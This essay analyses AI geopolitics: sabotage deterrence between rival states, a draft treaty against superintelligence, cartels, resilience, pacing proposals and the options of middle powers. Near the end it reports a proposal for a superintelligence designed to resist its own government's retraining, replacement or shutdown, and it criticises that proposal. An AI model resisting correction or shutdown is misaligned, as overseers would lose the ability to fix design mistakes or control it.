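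David Abecassis, another critic, worries that the line comes too late. He thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that states could use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier line if necessary. An earlier line is the better answer, because a government that waited until AI research no longer involved humans would be relying on an untested forecast. But an earlier line would also forbid more ordinary research, which would make it harder for the leader to accept.

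### What a blocker can see

A red line is of little use if a government cannot tell when its rival has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government might miss a breakthrough and find out only after its rival has become dominant, or might mistake normal work for a bid for dominance and attack needlessly.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 5 per cent of the large projects a government watches are real bids for dominance, and its intelligence services detect 90 per cent of these but also raise the alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless projects. For every hundred projects, there would be about 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so roughly two alarms in three would be mistaken. No one knows the real rates, but a government looking for something rare needs a very low rate of false alarms.

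Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that MAIM would help because it encourages rivals to inspect one another's data centres and verify where chips are. This is a fair reply, since a race without MAIM would not be calm either. But it is weaker for the period before inspections begin, when governments would be relying on spies and would already have plans for sabotage. A standing policy of attacking dangerous projects makes the consequences of each misreading worse.

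Good visibility might not be enough either. Delaney writes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. They could have an accurate picture of an American project and still not see it as a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect Chinese analysts to be as alert as American ones, and note that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when the stakes are low. So the agencies may well be ready, but political leaders would still have to believe their warnings.

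### Whether there are too many targets

Even a government with perfect information would have to do enough damage to block its rival. Mueller thinks crippling the American AI industry with physical attacks would take a large campaign rather than a few strikes with low casualties, because the industry is big and has many redundant parts.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a blocker only has to disrupt work at the frontier, which depends on a small number of huge data centres and a fragile supply of chips. Delaney agrees that computing power is currently concentrated but thinks a determined builder could eventually spread training across many sites or move it into hardened facilities. He adds that sabotage might work without destroying anything, because a builder that suspected an enemy of tampering with its models might not dare to use them in its armed forces.

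Both sides could be right, because a state could probably delay one project by several months and still be unable to stop a whole industry. A single national project would be easier to stop than the American industry, which has several leading companies, so an attack on one might let another take the lead.

### Escalation to war

Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive", and they warn that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence. Delaney thinks fear of American retaliation is a major reason China might hold back from sabotage. AI data centres support much of a modern country's economy and some of its military power, so an attack on them could look like the start of a larger war. According to Delaney, China also seems unable to show that long-range missiles launched at the United States were not carrying nuclear warheads.

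Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the builder is the aggressor. They say a bid for total dominance can be considered an act of war, so threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. They also deny that MAIM creates the danger, because they expect escalation with or without it if rivals race and do not cooperate. They see the ladder as a way to make that escalation slower and more predictable. They concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing from the leaders.

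Hendrycks and Khoja's argument from self-defence conflicts with another of their replies. Mueller explains that a preemptive war, against an enemy about to strike, may be legal, while a preventive war, to stop an enemy from becoming stronger later, usually is not. Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage under MAIM preemptive because it answers an imminent threat. But in reply to Abecassis, they say a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which gives rivals plenty of time. The more time there is, the less imminent the threat, and the more an attack looks like prevention. A state that waited until the threat was clearly imminent would have a better legal case but might act too late.

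The ladder is still better than no plan, because a government that has discussed small steps in advance is less likely to begin with a large one. But the builder has to recognise each step as a limited warning, and it might instead see the first moves of a war. The 17 per cent implied by Delaney's figures is too high for a government to treat escalation as an unlikely side effect, though it is not an estimate of the chance of nuclear war.

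### The difference from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Neither gains by attacking first, so neither attacks. Under MAIM, however, the blocker has to act before the rival finishes building its AI, because once the rival has a decisive advantage, the blocker may have nothing left to retaliate with.

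For this reason, some critics, including Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, say that MAIM lacks what made MAD stable. Hendrycks and Khoja report Wildeford's objections that the blocker's response would be less reliable than nuclear retaliation and that it might be harder to identify who carried it out.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they never meant the comparison between MAIM and MAD to be exact. They say MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and it does not depend on retaliation. Nor does the builder have to know who attacked it, since anyone who expects sabotage has a reason not to start. They also have the more modest aim of holding off a dangerous race for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

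This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM is a poor copy of MAD, but it means the two differ in an important way. MAD can last for decades without anyone acting, while MAIM lasts only if states are willing to attack whenever a rival goes too far and every project stays vulnerable. Each builder has a reason to protect its own project from attack, and if one succeeds, the arrangement collapses.

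Anonymous sabotage also works poorly as a step on the escalation ladder. It can slow a project, but it cannot warn the builder that China, for example, is running out of patience if the builder does not know that China was responsible. A blocker that wants to warn the builder has to reveal itself, and then it can no longer deny the attack.

### How a builder can avert an attack

The leading state must instead keep rivals from attacking its projects. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to do this.

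The builder can protect itself so that an attack seems unlikely to work. It might hide important sites, strengthen its computer security or keep spare capacity, including in allied countries. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and an enemy may look for whatever remains unprotected. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) bases its strategy on this kind of resilience, partly because it need not disrupt American progress. The builder could also attack first to destroy the rival's means of sabotage, but this might start the war it was trying to avoid.

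It can also threaten to retaliate. For a country that already has powerful armed forces, this may be cheaper than defending every data centre. It should work fairly well against a large, open attack, but less well against covert sabotage, because the attacker may expect to escape blame. Threatening to retaliate in kind may also not be enough. Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If China were far behind, it might accept losing its own AI projects in order to destroy America's, so the United States would have to threaten something worse.

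The builder can also reassure its rivals so they feel less need to attack. Mueller mentions joint AI development, openness about what a project is for and even leaving data centres deliberately vulnerable. He says Japan went to war in 1941 partly because its leaders found the alternative unbearable, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same. But reassurance is difficult when the rival already distrusts the builder. Mueller thinks it works best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour.

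A government can combine the three courses, but some of the measures conflict. It cannot both harden its data centres and leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival. It could make its threats more believable by placing likely targets near towns, where an attack would kill civilians and make escalation more likely, but Delaney recommends the opposite to supporters of MAIM. Mueller thinks better ways of tracing attacks are desirable under any strategy. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, although he admits that companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to do so.

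Mueller is less worried about an attack than Hendrycks and Khoja are. Major wars are rare because the harm they do is obvious, and he sees no clear reason why deterrence should work worse for AI unless leaders believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if it could then make better use of the technology. But he assumed in 2025 that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and would take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. Mollick's judgement that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI makes that assumption look less secure. If the change comes faster, governments will have less time to build defences and reassure others.

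### What a delay does not solve

Successfully blocking a rival does not make the blocker's own AI safe. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States builds because it worries more about a possible Chinese project than about losing control of its own AI. If it could block China completely, it would no longer have that reason to take the risk. But if it kept building anyway, the risk would fall only if the government used the extra time to be more careful.

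Blocking is therefore most useful to a state that is also willing to hold back. The rival may also find blocking more acceptable from such a state. Delaney expects the United States to react much more aggressively if China sabotages American projects while racing ahead with its own. He thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

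A rival that has lost a project may also try harder next time. If it cannot buy chips, it has more reason to make them, and after an attack on its data centres it has more reason to disperse them and hide what they do. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection as evidence of aggressive intentions, but a country that had just been attacked would protect itself whatever its intentions. The next project would be harder to watch and sabotage, so the blocker might have to choose between a more violent attack and letting the project go ahead.

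## Whether building and blocking exhaust the options

A state faces two separate decisions, one about its own AI and one about a rival's. It can build its own AI or refrain, and it can accept the rival's project, hinder it or bargain over it. Either choice about its own AI is compatible with any of the three responses to the rival, which makes six combinations. The argument that a state must either build first or block leaves out several of them.

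### Six combinations

| | Accept the rival's project | Hinder it | Bargain over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Racing in the open; preparing to withstand the rival's AI | Racing while withholding chips or threatening sabotage | A joint project; a cartel of leading states and companies; gaining a lead and then slowing down |
| Refrain | Acquiescence | Sanctions or sabotage by a state with no leading project | A moratorium |

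The upper row covers a little more than building in the strict sense, because it includes states that keep developing powerful AI without needing to be the first to have it.

A state can build and block at once, and many American proposals do both. In a paper on how the rivalry might look in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, that they already have far more compute, and that their main task is to avoid helping China catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose both, combining MAIM with efforts to stay competitive and to keep advanced chips from spreading, as Mazarr explains. MAIM alone does not require a state to build, since a government could threaten a rival's project without having one of its own.

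A state that accepts a rival's project leaves the rival to decide how careful to be and what to use the AI for. Hindering the project risks escalation, and if the state bargains instead, the rival may break its word. A government can also take a different approach to each rival. For example, the United States could bargain with China and hinder everyone else.

Not every state can choose every option in the table. While China is behind, it cannot gain a lead and then slow down, and Russia could hardly choose any option in the upper row.

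### A treaty against superintelligence

The two-option argument assumes that someone will build superintelligence unless others stop them. Supporters of a treaty think states could instead agree not to build it. In a trust dilemma, each government keeps building only because it expects the others to.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, the United States and China would sign first and bring in other countries later. The two would form an executive council, and a technical body under it would track chips and monitor data centres.

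The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that limit by 2025. People could keep using existing models, but owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

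The draft also restricts research, because otherwise a limit on computation would gradually stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling would therefore produce a model that once needed 27 times as much computation, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors would have seen no violation. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

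If the treaty held, neither power would need to fear the other's sudden dominance, and neither would be running the kind of project most likely to escape control. The treaty offers more protection against loss of control than any other alternative. The United States would sacrifice the most, because it would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with lost benefits, costs to industry and the risk that inspectors learn secrets. They admit that governments could abuse the powers needed to track chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence.

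One objection is that the two governments will not sign. Scher and colleagues concede that neither was worried enough in mid-2025, and they propose starting with easier steps. The two countries would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and later agree to limits on training.

This is a sensible way to build trust, but the early steps would not slow anything down, and Scher and colleagues also explain that waiting is dangerous because chips will spread and governments may build secret data centres. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, controls would have to cover its use as well as its training. The treaty may therefore be much harder to enforce by the time the gradual path leads to it.

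States could also make a narrower bargain, in which development continues but nobody deploys a very powerful system until both sides accept that it is safe, and then only for certain purposes. Medical research would probably be uncontroversial, while physics with military uses would not. The weakness is that each side would already have the system when it had to keep its promise.

The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, asks for even less. They argue that the United States need not trust China, share its best models or slow down to gain from cooperating on safety. Both countries want to contain AI-driven cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. Such cooperation is easier to agree on because it does not slow the race, but for the same reason it does little to reduce the risk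 of losing control of a superintelligence.

### The dead zone and the cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that a treaty limiting AI itself could work. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology is in this zone if its military and civilian uses look alike and it is widely used across the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the uses apart would also learn valuable secrets.

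Unlike AI, nuclear technology is a small, separate part of industry, so an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. To find out whether an army or a delivery company was using an AI model, an inspector would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it. A state might therefore refuse inspection even if it wanted limits on AI.

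The argument applies only partly to MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty would ban all general-purpose training above a certain size, so inspectors would not need to know whether a large run was military or civilian. But inspections could still expose secrets, because developers would have to show inspectors the code and data for the medium-sized runs that the treaty allows. Whether inspectors can check chips without learning too much is partly a technical question.

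Vaynman and Volpe would try to keep military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI. The leading states and companies would form a cartel to set common standards. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on special hardware or explain their decisions in a form that people can check.

Governments have previously made weapons easier to recognise, sometimes without meaning to. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could easily tell the two apart.

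The cartel would impose stricter rules on outsiders and require them to adopt its standards before they could obtain advanced military AI. Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments are large customers and can insist on certified products. Exclusion can also be expensive: the American chemical industry faced losses of $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments can also lower the cost of compliance by providing customs checks and other enforcement that a company could not organise alone.

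A cartel could improve security by making it harder for a country to disguise an arms build-up as ordinary business. It would do much less about loss of control, because a company could train a dangerously capable model for civilian customers and still obey every rule about marking military systems.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their plan would fail if the first state to reach AGI could eliminate its adversaries, or if a cheat could keep a secret advantage for long, because the temptation to break the rules would be too strong. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones close together, so they assume that premise 2 is false. The cartel is therefore of little use to a government that fears a decisive advantage. It might still be a useful start, because states that can recognise one another's military AI could later agree to limit the most dangerous kinds.

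### Withstanding a rival's lead

Two strategies from RAND researchers also reject premise 2, but they rely on resilience. If a country can withstand whatever a rival's AI does to it and still retaliate, the rival's lead is unwelcome but not decisive.

Mazarr calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. Even very intelligent machines may make slow progress in biology or strategy, where many causes interact, and people would still need to test discoveries and build factories for new products. There would then be no single moment when one state could dominate the rest. Mazarr worries more about separate dangers, such as an engineered disease, an attack on a power grid or an AI system that causes harm on its own.

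His strategy has four parts:

- the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and show restraint in how they use new capabilities
- the United States improves its intelligence on foreign AI, including signs of misuse and loss of control
- it keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind
- it makes its AI industry and the rest of society much harder to damage

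The last part matters most to Mazarr. It includes better computer security, spare capacity, dispersed data centres and practice at running essential services when some systems have failed. It is meant to preserve a state's ability to retaliate against an attacker with superior AI. Mazarr considers the need to preserve that ability the true lesson of mutual assured destruction, and he thinks MAIM reverses it.

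Under the strategy Frelinger and Mueller call AGI Rideout, the United States would strengthen its AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. It would try to avoid disaster whatever course AI took and keep as many options open as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Rideout may therefore depend less than Resilient Equilibrium on gradual progress, although the countermeasures would still have to be ready in time.

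Resilience could also help a country compete. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, examines scenarios in which AI accidents harm some countries more than others, and finds that even a modest advantage in resilience could become decisive over time. If so, a government could justify spending on resilience to people who care only about beating China.

Resilience appeals on security grounds mainly because a resilient country does not need to attack anyone. It can also make many of its preparations without a rival's consent. Resilience does less to keep AI under control. Spare systems and good security would reduce the damage from an AI that escaped its developers, as long as it was not far more capable than the people trying to contain it. But companies would keep training stronger models, and resilience alone would not make those models safe. Mazarr's programme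 includes work on alignment and control, which helps, but he does not make progress depend on it.

Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would produce at least one catastrophic technology that nobody could defend against in practice. Some weapons are far cheaper to use than to defend against, and biological weapons may be among them. Even where defence wins in the end, as it might in computer security, attackers could have the advantage for a while.

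Mazarr can reply that he does not expect such a sudden, general leap, and that in the meantime better preparation can reduce most of the dangers. He says neither Washington nor Beijing has behaved as if defeat were approaching, but he admits that a single profound threshold could change this. The disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. Resilience is a good investment at any speed, but a government should not rely on it alone unless it is fairly confident that progress will be slow enough for defences to keep up.

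Resilience can also hinder an agreement. Mazarr wants to hide and disperse parts of the AI industry, while MIRI's treaty would gather chips into a few sites that inspectors can reach. A country that spent several years dispersing its data centres would have to reverse much of that work before it could sign.

### Joint projects and shared benefits

Premise 3 is that other states cannot trust the holder of superintelligence. A joint project would try to solve this by having no single holder. The rivals would pool their money, chips and researchers, much as countries pooled resources for the International Space Station, and share control of the result. Each could see what the others were doing, and certain uses of the system could require the consent of more than one government.

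The project would improve each member's security if no member could take the technology home and use it alone. That condition is hard to meet, because a partner who understood the system well enough to check it might also be able to copy it. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion while increasing its ability to attack. He still thinks a smaller project between the United States and its allies, without China, could help, because Beijing might feel safer if it expected the allies to restrain Washington.

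A joint project would remove the pressure to finish before a competitor, so its members could wait for better safety research. But they would still be trying to build superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including an international body, knows how to align it. Sharing control of the project among governments does not help if they cannot control the system it produces.

This is more a reason to delay a joint project than to reject one. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending their moratorium. Delay matters because, if a project began before researchers had solved the safety problem, the people running it would need unusual discipline to stop and wait for a solution.

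Sharing benefits is easier than sharing control, because the leader only has to give others some of the wealth, medicine or technology that its AI produces. This may be enough for a country that mainly fears being left poor, but it would reassure a country that fears conquest much less, because a leader with a decisive advantage could stop sharing at any time.

### Acquiescence

A state can also let its rival go ahead. Great powers dislike this but sometimes accept it, as when the United States let the Soviet Union develop nuclear weapons rather than attack to keep its own monopoly. Accepting a rival's lead makes most sense for a state that trusts the leading state, or that agrees with Fearon and expects its own nuclear weapons to keep it independent.

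How acquiescence affects the risk of losing control of AI depends on what the leader does next. With no rival close behind, the leader could take more time over safety, or it could go just as fast, for profit or because it still thought its lead was too small. A state that has acquiesced will have very little say in this, but it will share the consequences if the leader loses control.

A fair objection to acquiescence is that it may be impossible to reverse. Once the leader has a decisive advantage, a state that was wrong to trust it will have no remedy. This objection is nearly conclusive if premises 2 and 3 are both true. It is weaker if either is doubtful, because the alternatives also carry irreversible risks, including nuclear war. A government can also acquiesce provisionally, accepting the rival's current project while watching it closely and trying to negotiate, but it should expect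 its bargaining power to shrink as the project advances.

### Gaining a lead and spending it on caution

Many supporters of building say they want a lead so that they have time to be careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is the most prominent recent proposal to start using that lead. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, and that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He expects that progress will still seem fast.

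Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei, who does not want to stop training, proposes three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace, and eventually coordination would become global. He accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

In a simple model, a country that slows its AI development can give safety researchers only as many extra months as it leads by, whatever pace it chooses. Suppose China is six months behind the United States and keeps moving at the pace that American companies have kept until now. If the Americans slow to half that pace, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, and China catches up after a year. The Americans make six months' worth of progress in that year, so safety researchers gain six months. If the Americans slow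 to a quarter of the old pace, China catches up after eight months, in which the Americans make two months' worth of progress, so safety researchers again gain six months.

The model is probably too pessimistic because it treats China's pace as independent of America's. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow. According to ChinaTalk, the United States would lose much of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited compute or automated research. Holding finished models back for testing might not reduce the lead at all, but it would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, where a loss of control could also begin.

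Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that measuring America's lead in months overlooks its main advantage, which is having nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research, compute increasingly determines how many AI researchers and experiments a country can run. It also determines how many AI workers the country can use in its economy or armed forces. A country with this advantage could slow down for a while and still expect to outproduce its rival later.

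Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a similar figure, ten to one, and estimates that the specific demands of most safety campaigners would set the United States back by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent in the race. That estimate covers rules for companies, not a deliberate slowdown of the kind Amodei wants.

Parrack considers several ways the compute advantage might not be enough. China might pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart. Export controls might fail, or the United States might misjudge the gap and lose its lead by accident. The first two dangers show how much this strategy depends on both building and blocking, because the leader needs large projects of its own and must keep advanced chips away from its rival for as long as the slowdown lasts.

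China objects for much the same reason. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi said Amodei's proposal came from a "Cold War playbook". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

Part of this complaint is hard to answer, because in Amodei's plan China joins at the last step, after the democracies have agreed among themselves and while they are still trying to stay ahead. A Chinese official who remembered Amodei's "eternal 1991" could reasonably conclude that the United States meant to slow down only until it could win safely.

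One reply is that a slower American programme gives China more time before it might face a decisive advantage, so China gains some security even from a slowdown designed for American benefit. Another is that, if ChinaTalk is right, the United States could begin without an agreement, so China's refusal would not prevent the first two steps, though it would affect the third. If the safety problem takes ten years to solve, a lead of six or even fourteen months will not be enough, and the United States will need terms that China can accept.

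Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop building powerful AI while China continues, but asks what a lead means. He argues that Amodei does not make clear which abilities matter, how large an advantage would be enough, or how a slightly better model would defeat a country with more factories and engineers. Bauschard also doubts that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factories and engineers irrelevant.

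The plan also needs a leader who will slow down, and none of the people Qian asked in Washington could say when that would happen. A government that wants to be believed should probably state how large a lead, or what danger signs in its own models, would make it slow down, and let outsiders check. Without such a commitment, Beijing can't tell whether the government wants a lead so that it can be careful or so that it can win.

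### Building and blocking behind the alternatives

A sceptic might say that the alternatives bring back the two options they were supposed to replace. This is partly true, since every alternative except acquiescence needs some building or blocking. Mazarr's strategy requires continued investment in AI, a cartel must be able to withhold technology from outsiders, and a joint project would have to worry about any state that started a rival one.

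MIRI's treaty needs the most blocking. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. The treaty therefore lets its members use trade restrictions, visa bans, asset freezes and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks against anyone trying to build superintelligence. Abecassis, who helped write the draft, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

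In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI proposes a similar ban with milder penalties. Countries that joined would respond to those that didn't with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and work to prevent it abroad.

Unlike blocking that helps one side win, this kind also binds the states that enforce the limit. A target can comply without leaving itself at the enforcer's mercy, which gives it a better reason to stop. States that sign the treaty also accept the penalties in advance. An attack on a country that never signed, and so never accepted them, would be blocking in the full sense, with the usual danger of war.

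Enforcement would be hardest between the two founders, the United States and China. MIRI explains that they would at first be the only members of the executive council, which would act by unanimous consent. If one accused the other of cheating, it probably could not count on the council for a ruling. It would have to rely on its own intelligence services and ability to hinder the other's project.

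A founder of the treaty might also consider building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A state that had kept its chips and experts could do so fairly quickly. That ability might reassure its own government, but it would give the other founder another reason to worry.

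## The choice for states that can neither lead nor block alone

Most governments can neither build superintelligence first nor stop the states that might. Even if the four-premise argument is sound, they may be unable to act on it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a study from the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, predicts that an unchecked race would end in one state's dominance, a loss of control or a war between great powers. A middle power would suffer in all three cases and could do little alone to prevent any of them.

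Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites an estimate that private investment in American AI approached $286 billion in 2025. The European Union's programme for large AI data centres offers up to €10 billion of public money and is meant to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Middle powers also struggle to keep their talent. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind a major strategic loss for Britain, and argues that middle powers need national AI strategies.

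Blocking by force is no easier. A middle power might damage one American or Chinese data centre, but it could hardly keep attacking while a much stronger country retaliated. Nuclear weapons help protect Britain and France from conquest, but few people would believe that either would risk nuclear war over another country's data centres.

### Aligning with a leader

The simplest course is to choose a side. The United Arab Emirates used its money, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme, and gained access to advanced models in return. Chatham House considers this a strategic choice made from a position of strength. A poorer country would have less to offer and would probably get worse terms.

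In November 2026 nine countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration. They promised to protect AI supply chains together and to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

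The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, and Washington may want its partners to stay out of competing initiatives. Brookings describes a draft letter in which the State Department would tell countries that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined as well as Pax Silica. But the wording could also cover a project run by middle powers themselves. Reuters, which reported the draft in August, could not establish whether the department would send it.

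*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls alignment with a leading AI power the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of what it builds, avoids a devastating war and then chooses to respect its ally's independence, which the ally could no longer enforce. If the chances of these four outcomes were 60, 80, 80 and 90 per cent, the wager would succeed about 35 per cent of the time. That figure makes alignment look worse than it is, because a neutral country would also suffer from a great war or an uncontrolled AI. Aligning mostly affects who is likely to win and what the country gets for helping.

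An essay from the research group Forethought argues that American allies can bargain for better terms because the United States needs their chips and chip-making equipment to beat China. It says the allies should insist on the same commercial access to frontier AI as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. They could host data centres, buy shares in the AI companies and support American foreign policy. If Washington still refused, they would threaten to supply China instead. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres, which would let them destroy the centres if the United States withdrew access.

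The threat to change sides is the weakest part of this plan. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make many of the components that would give the threat force, but they also rely on American help against China. Forethought admits that the idea is far outside what politicians would now consider.

Forethought's fallback is for the United States to design its superintelligence to refuse any order to crush other countries. To be fully binding, the system would have to resist American attempts to retrain it, replace it or switch it off. The essay acknowledges that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, and that outsiders would find the design very hard to verify. It would also prevent the United States from using those same measures to correct a design mistake, so middle powers would be safer from American domination but more exposed to the risk of humans losing control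 of AI.

### An ally's AI and a rival's

Alignment is attractive partly because an ally's AI seems safer to depend on than a rival's. An American export-control directive made this less obvious in June 2026. It required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including users in allied countries, until the government lifted the controls.

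A friendly company can also withhold a service on its own initiative. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, recalls that Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection in 2022 on the way to attack Russian ships. Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area, and Ukraine could not compel him to do so.

Dependence on China has different risks. Chinese companies release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. China cannot withdraw a copy that a country already has, so an open Chinese model may be more dependable in a crisis than an American one reached over the internet. But hidden faults are difficult to rule out, and Brookings expects regulators and security services to reject Chinese control systems in places such as hospitals and power grids, whatever they cost.

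A sensible middle power would prefer an ally's AI where it most fears sabotage, and keep an open model in reserve in case the ally cut off access. This works for ordinary AI, but an ally with a decisive advantage would no longer need the middle power's chips, bases or diplomatic support, and its future governments might be less friendly.

### Pooling resources and keeping some independence

Middle powers could reduce their dependence by working together. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the things that need scale, such as data centres and large training runs, while each keeps control of how it uses the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, transport, hospitals and other critical services, where buyers care about security as well as price.

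Public authorities could be such a project's first customers. In the EU, they buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1 per cent of that to jointly developed systems would provide €20 billion a year, twice the maximum public funding for the data-centre programme. According to Brookings, the European aircraft maker Airbus had firm orders and clear responsibility for delivering a product, whereas Gaia-X, a European cloud project, spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies.

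Japan has taken a step towards AI independence with Noetra, a venture backed by 44 companies and organisations that is developing AI models for robots and industry. Independence is still hard to achieve, because Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which will leave it exposed to American export rules, and its most ambitious model is due around 2030. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* finds that Canada and Britain have excellent research but lack scale and have often struggled to put AI to practical use.

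Countries can also hedge by mixing American, Chinese and domestic technology so they can change suppliers. Chatham House thinks this suits technically advanced states such as Japan and Singapore, but warns that it is complicated and may make every supplier suspicious.

These measures are worthwhile if AI progresses gradually, because they preserve bargaining power and keep essential services running. They are much less useful against a superintelligence that arrives before the projects are finished. A coalition could try to build superintelligence itself, but Brookings says no group of middle powers can match American or Chinese spending. A third serious competitor would also give the leaders another reason to hurry.

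### Control of a scarce input

A few middle powers make things that the leaders cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. South Korea is a leading producer of the high-bandwidth memory used with those chips, and Europe and Japan supply much of the optics, materials and production equipment.

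Chatham House describes ASML as a bargaining chip for the Netherlands. But using it against the United States would be risky. Brookings warns that Washington could respond even to a cautious middle-power project by restricting advanced chips, tightening the terms of cloud contracts or putting pressure on military relationships. American rules already cover some equipment made abroad with American technology. Brookings would therefore rather present mutual dependence as a reason for all sides to show restraint than use it as a threat.

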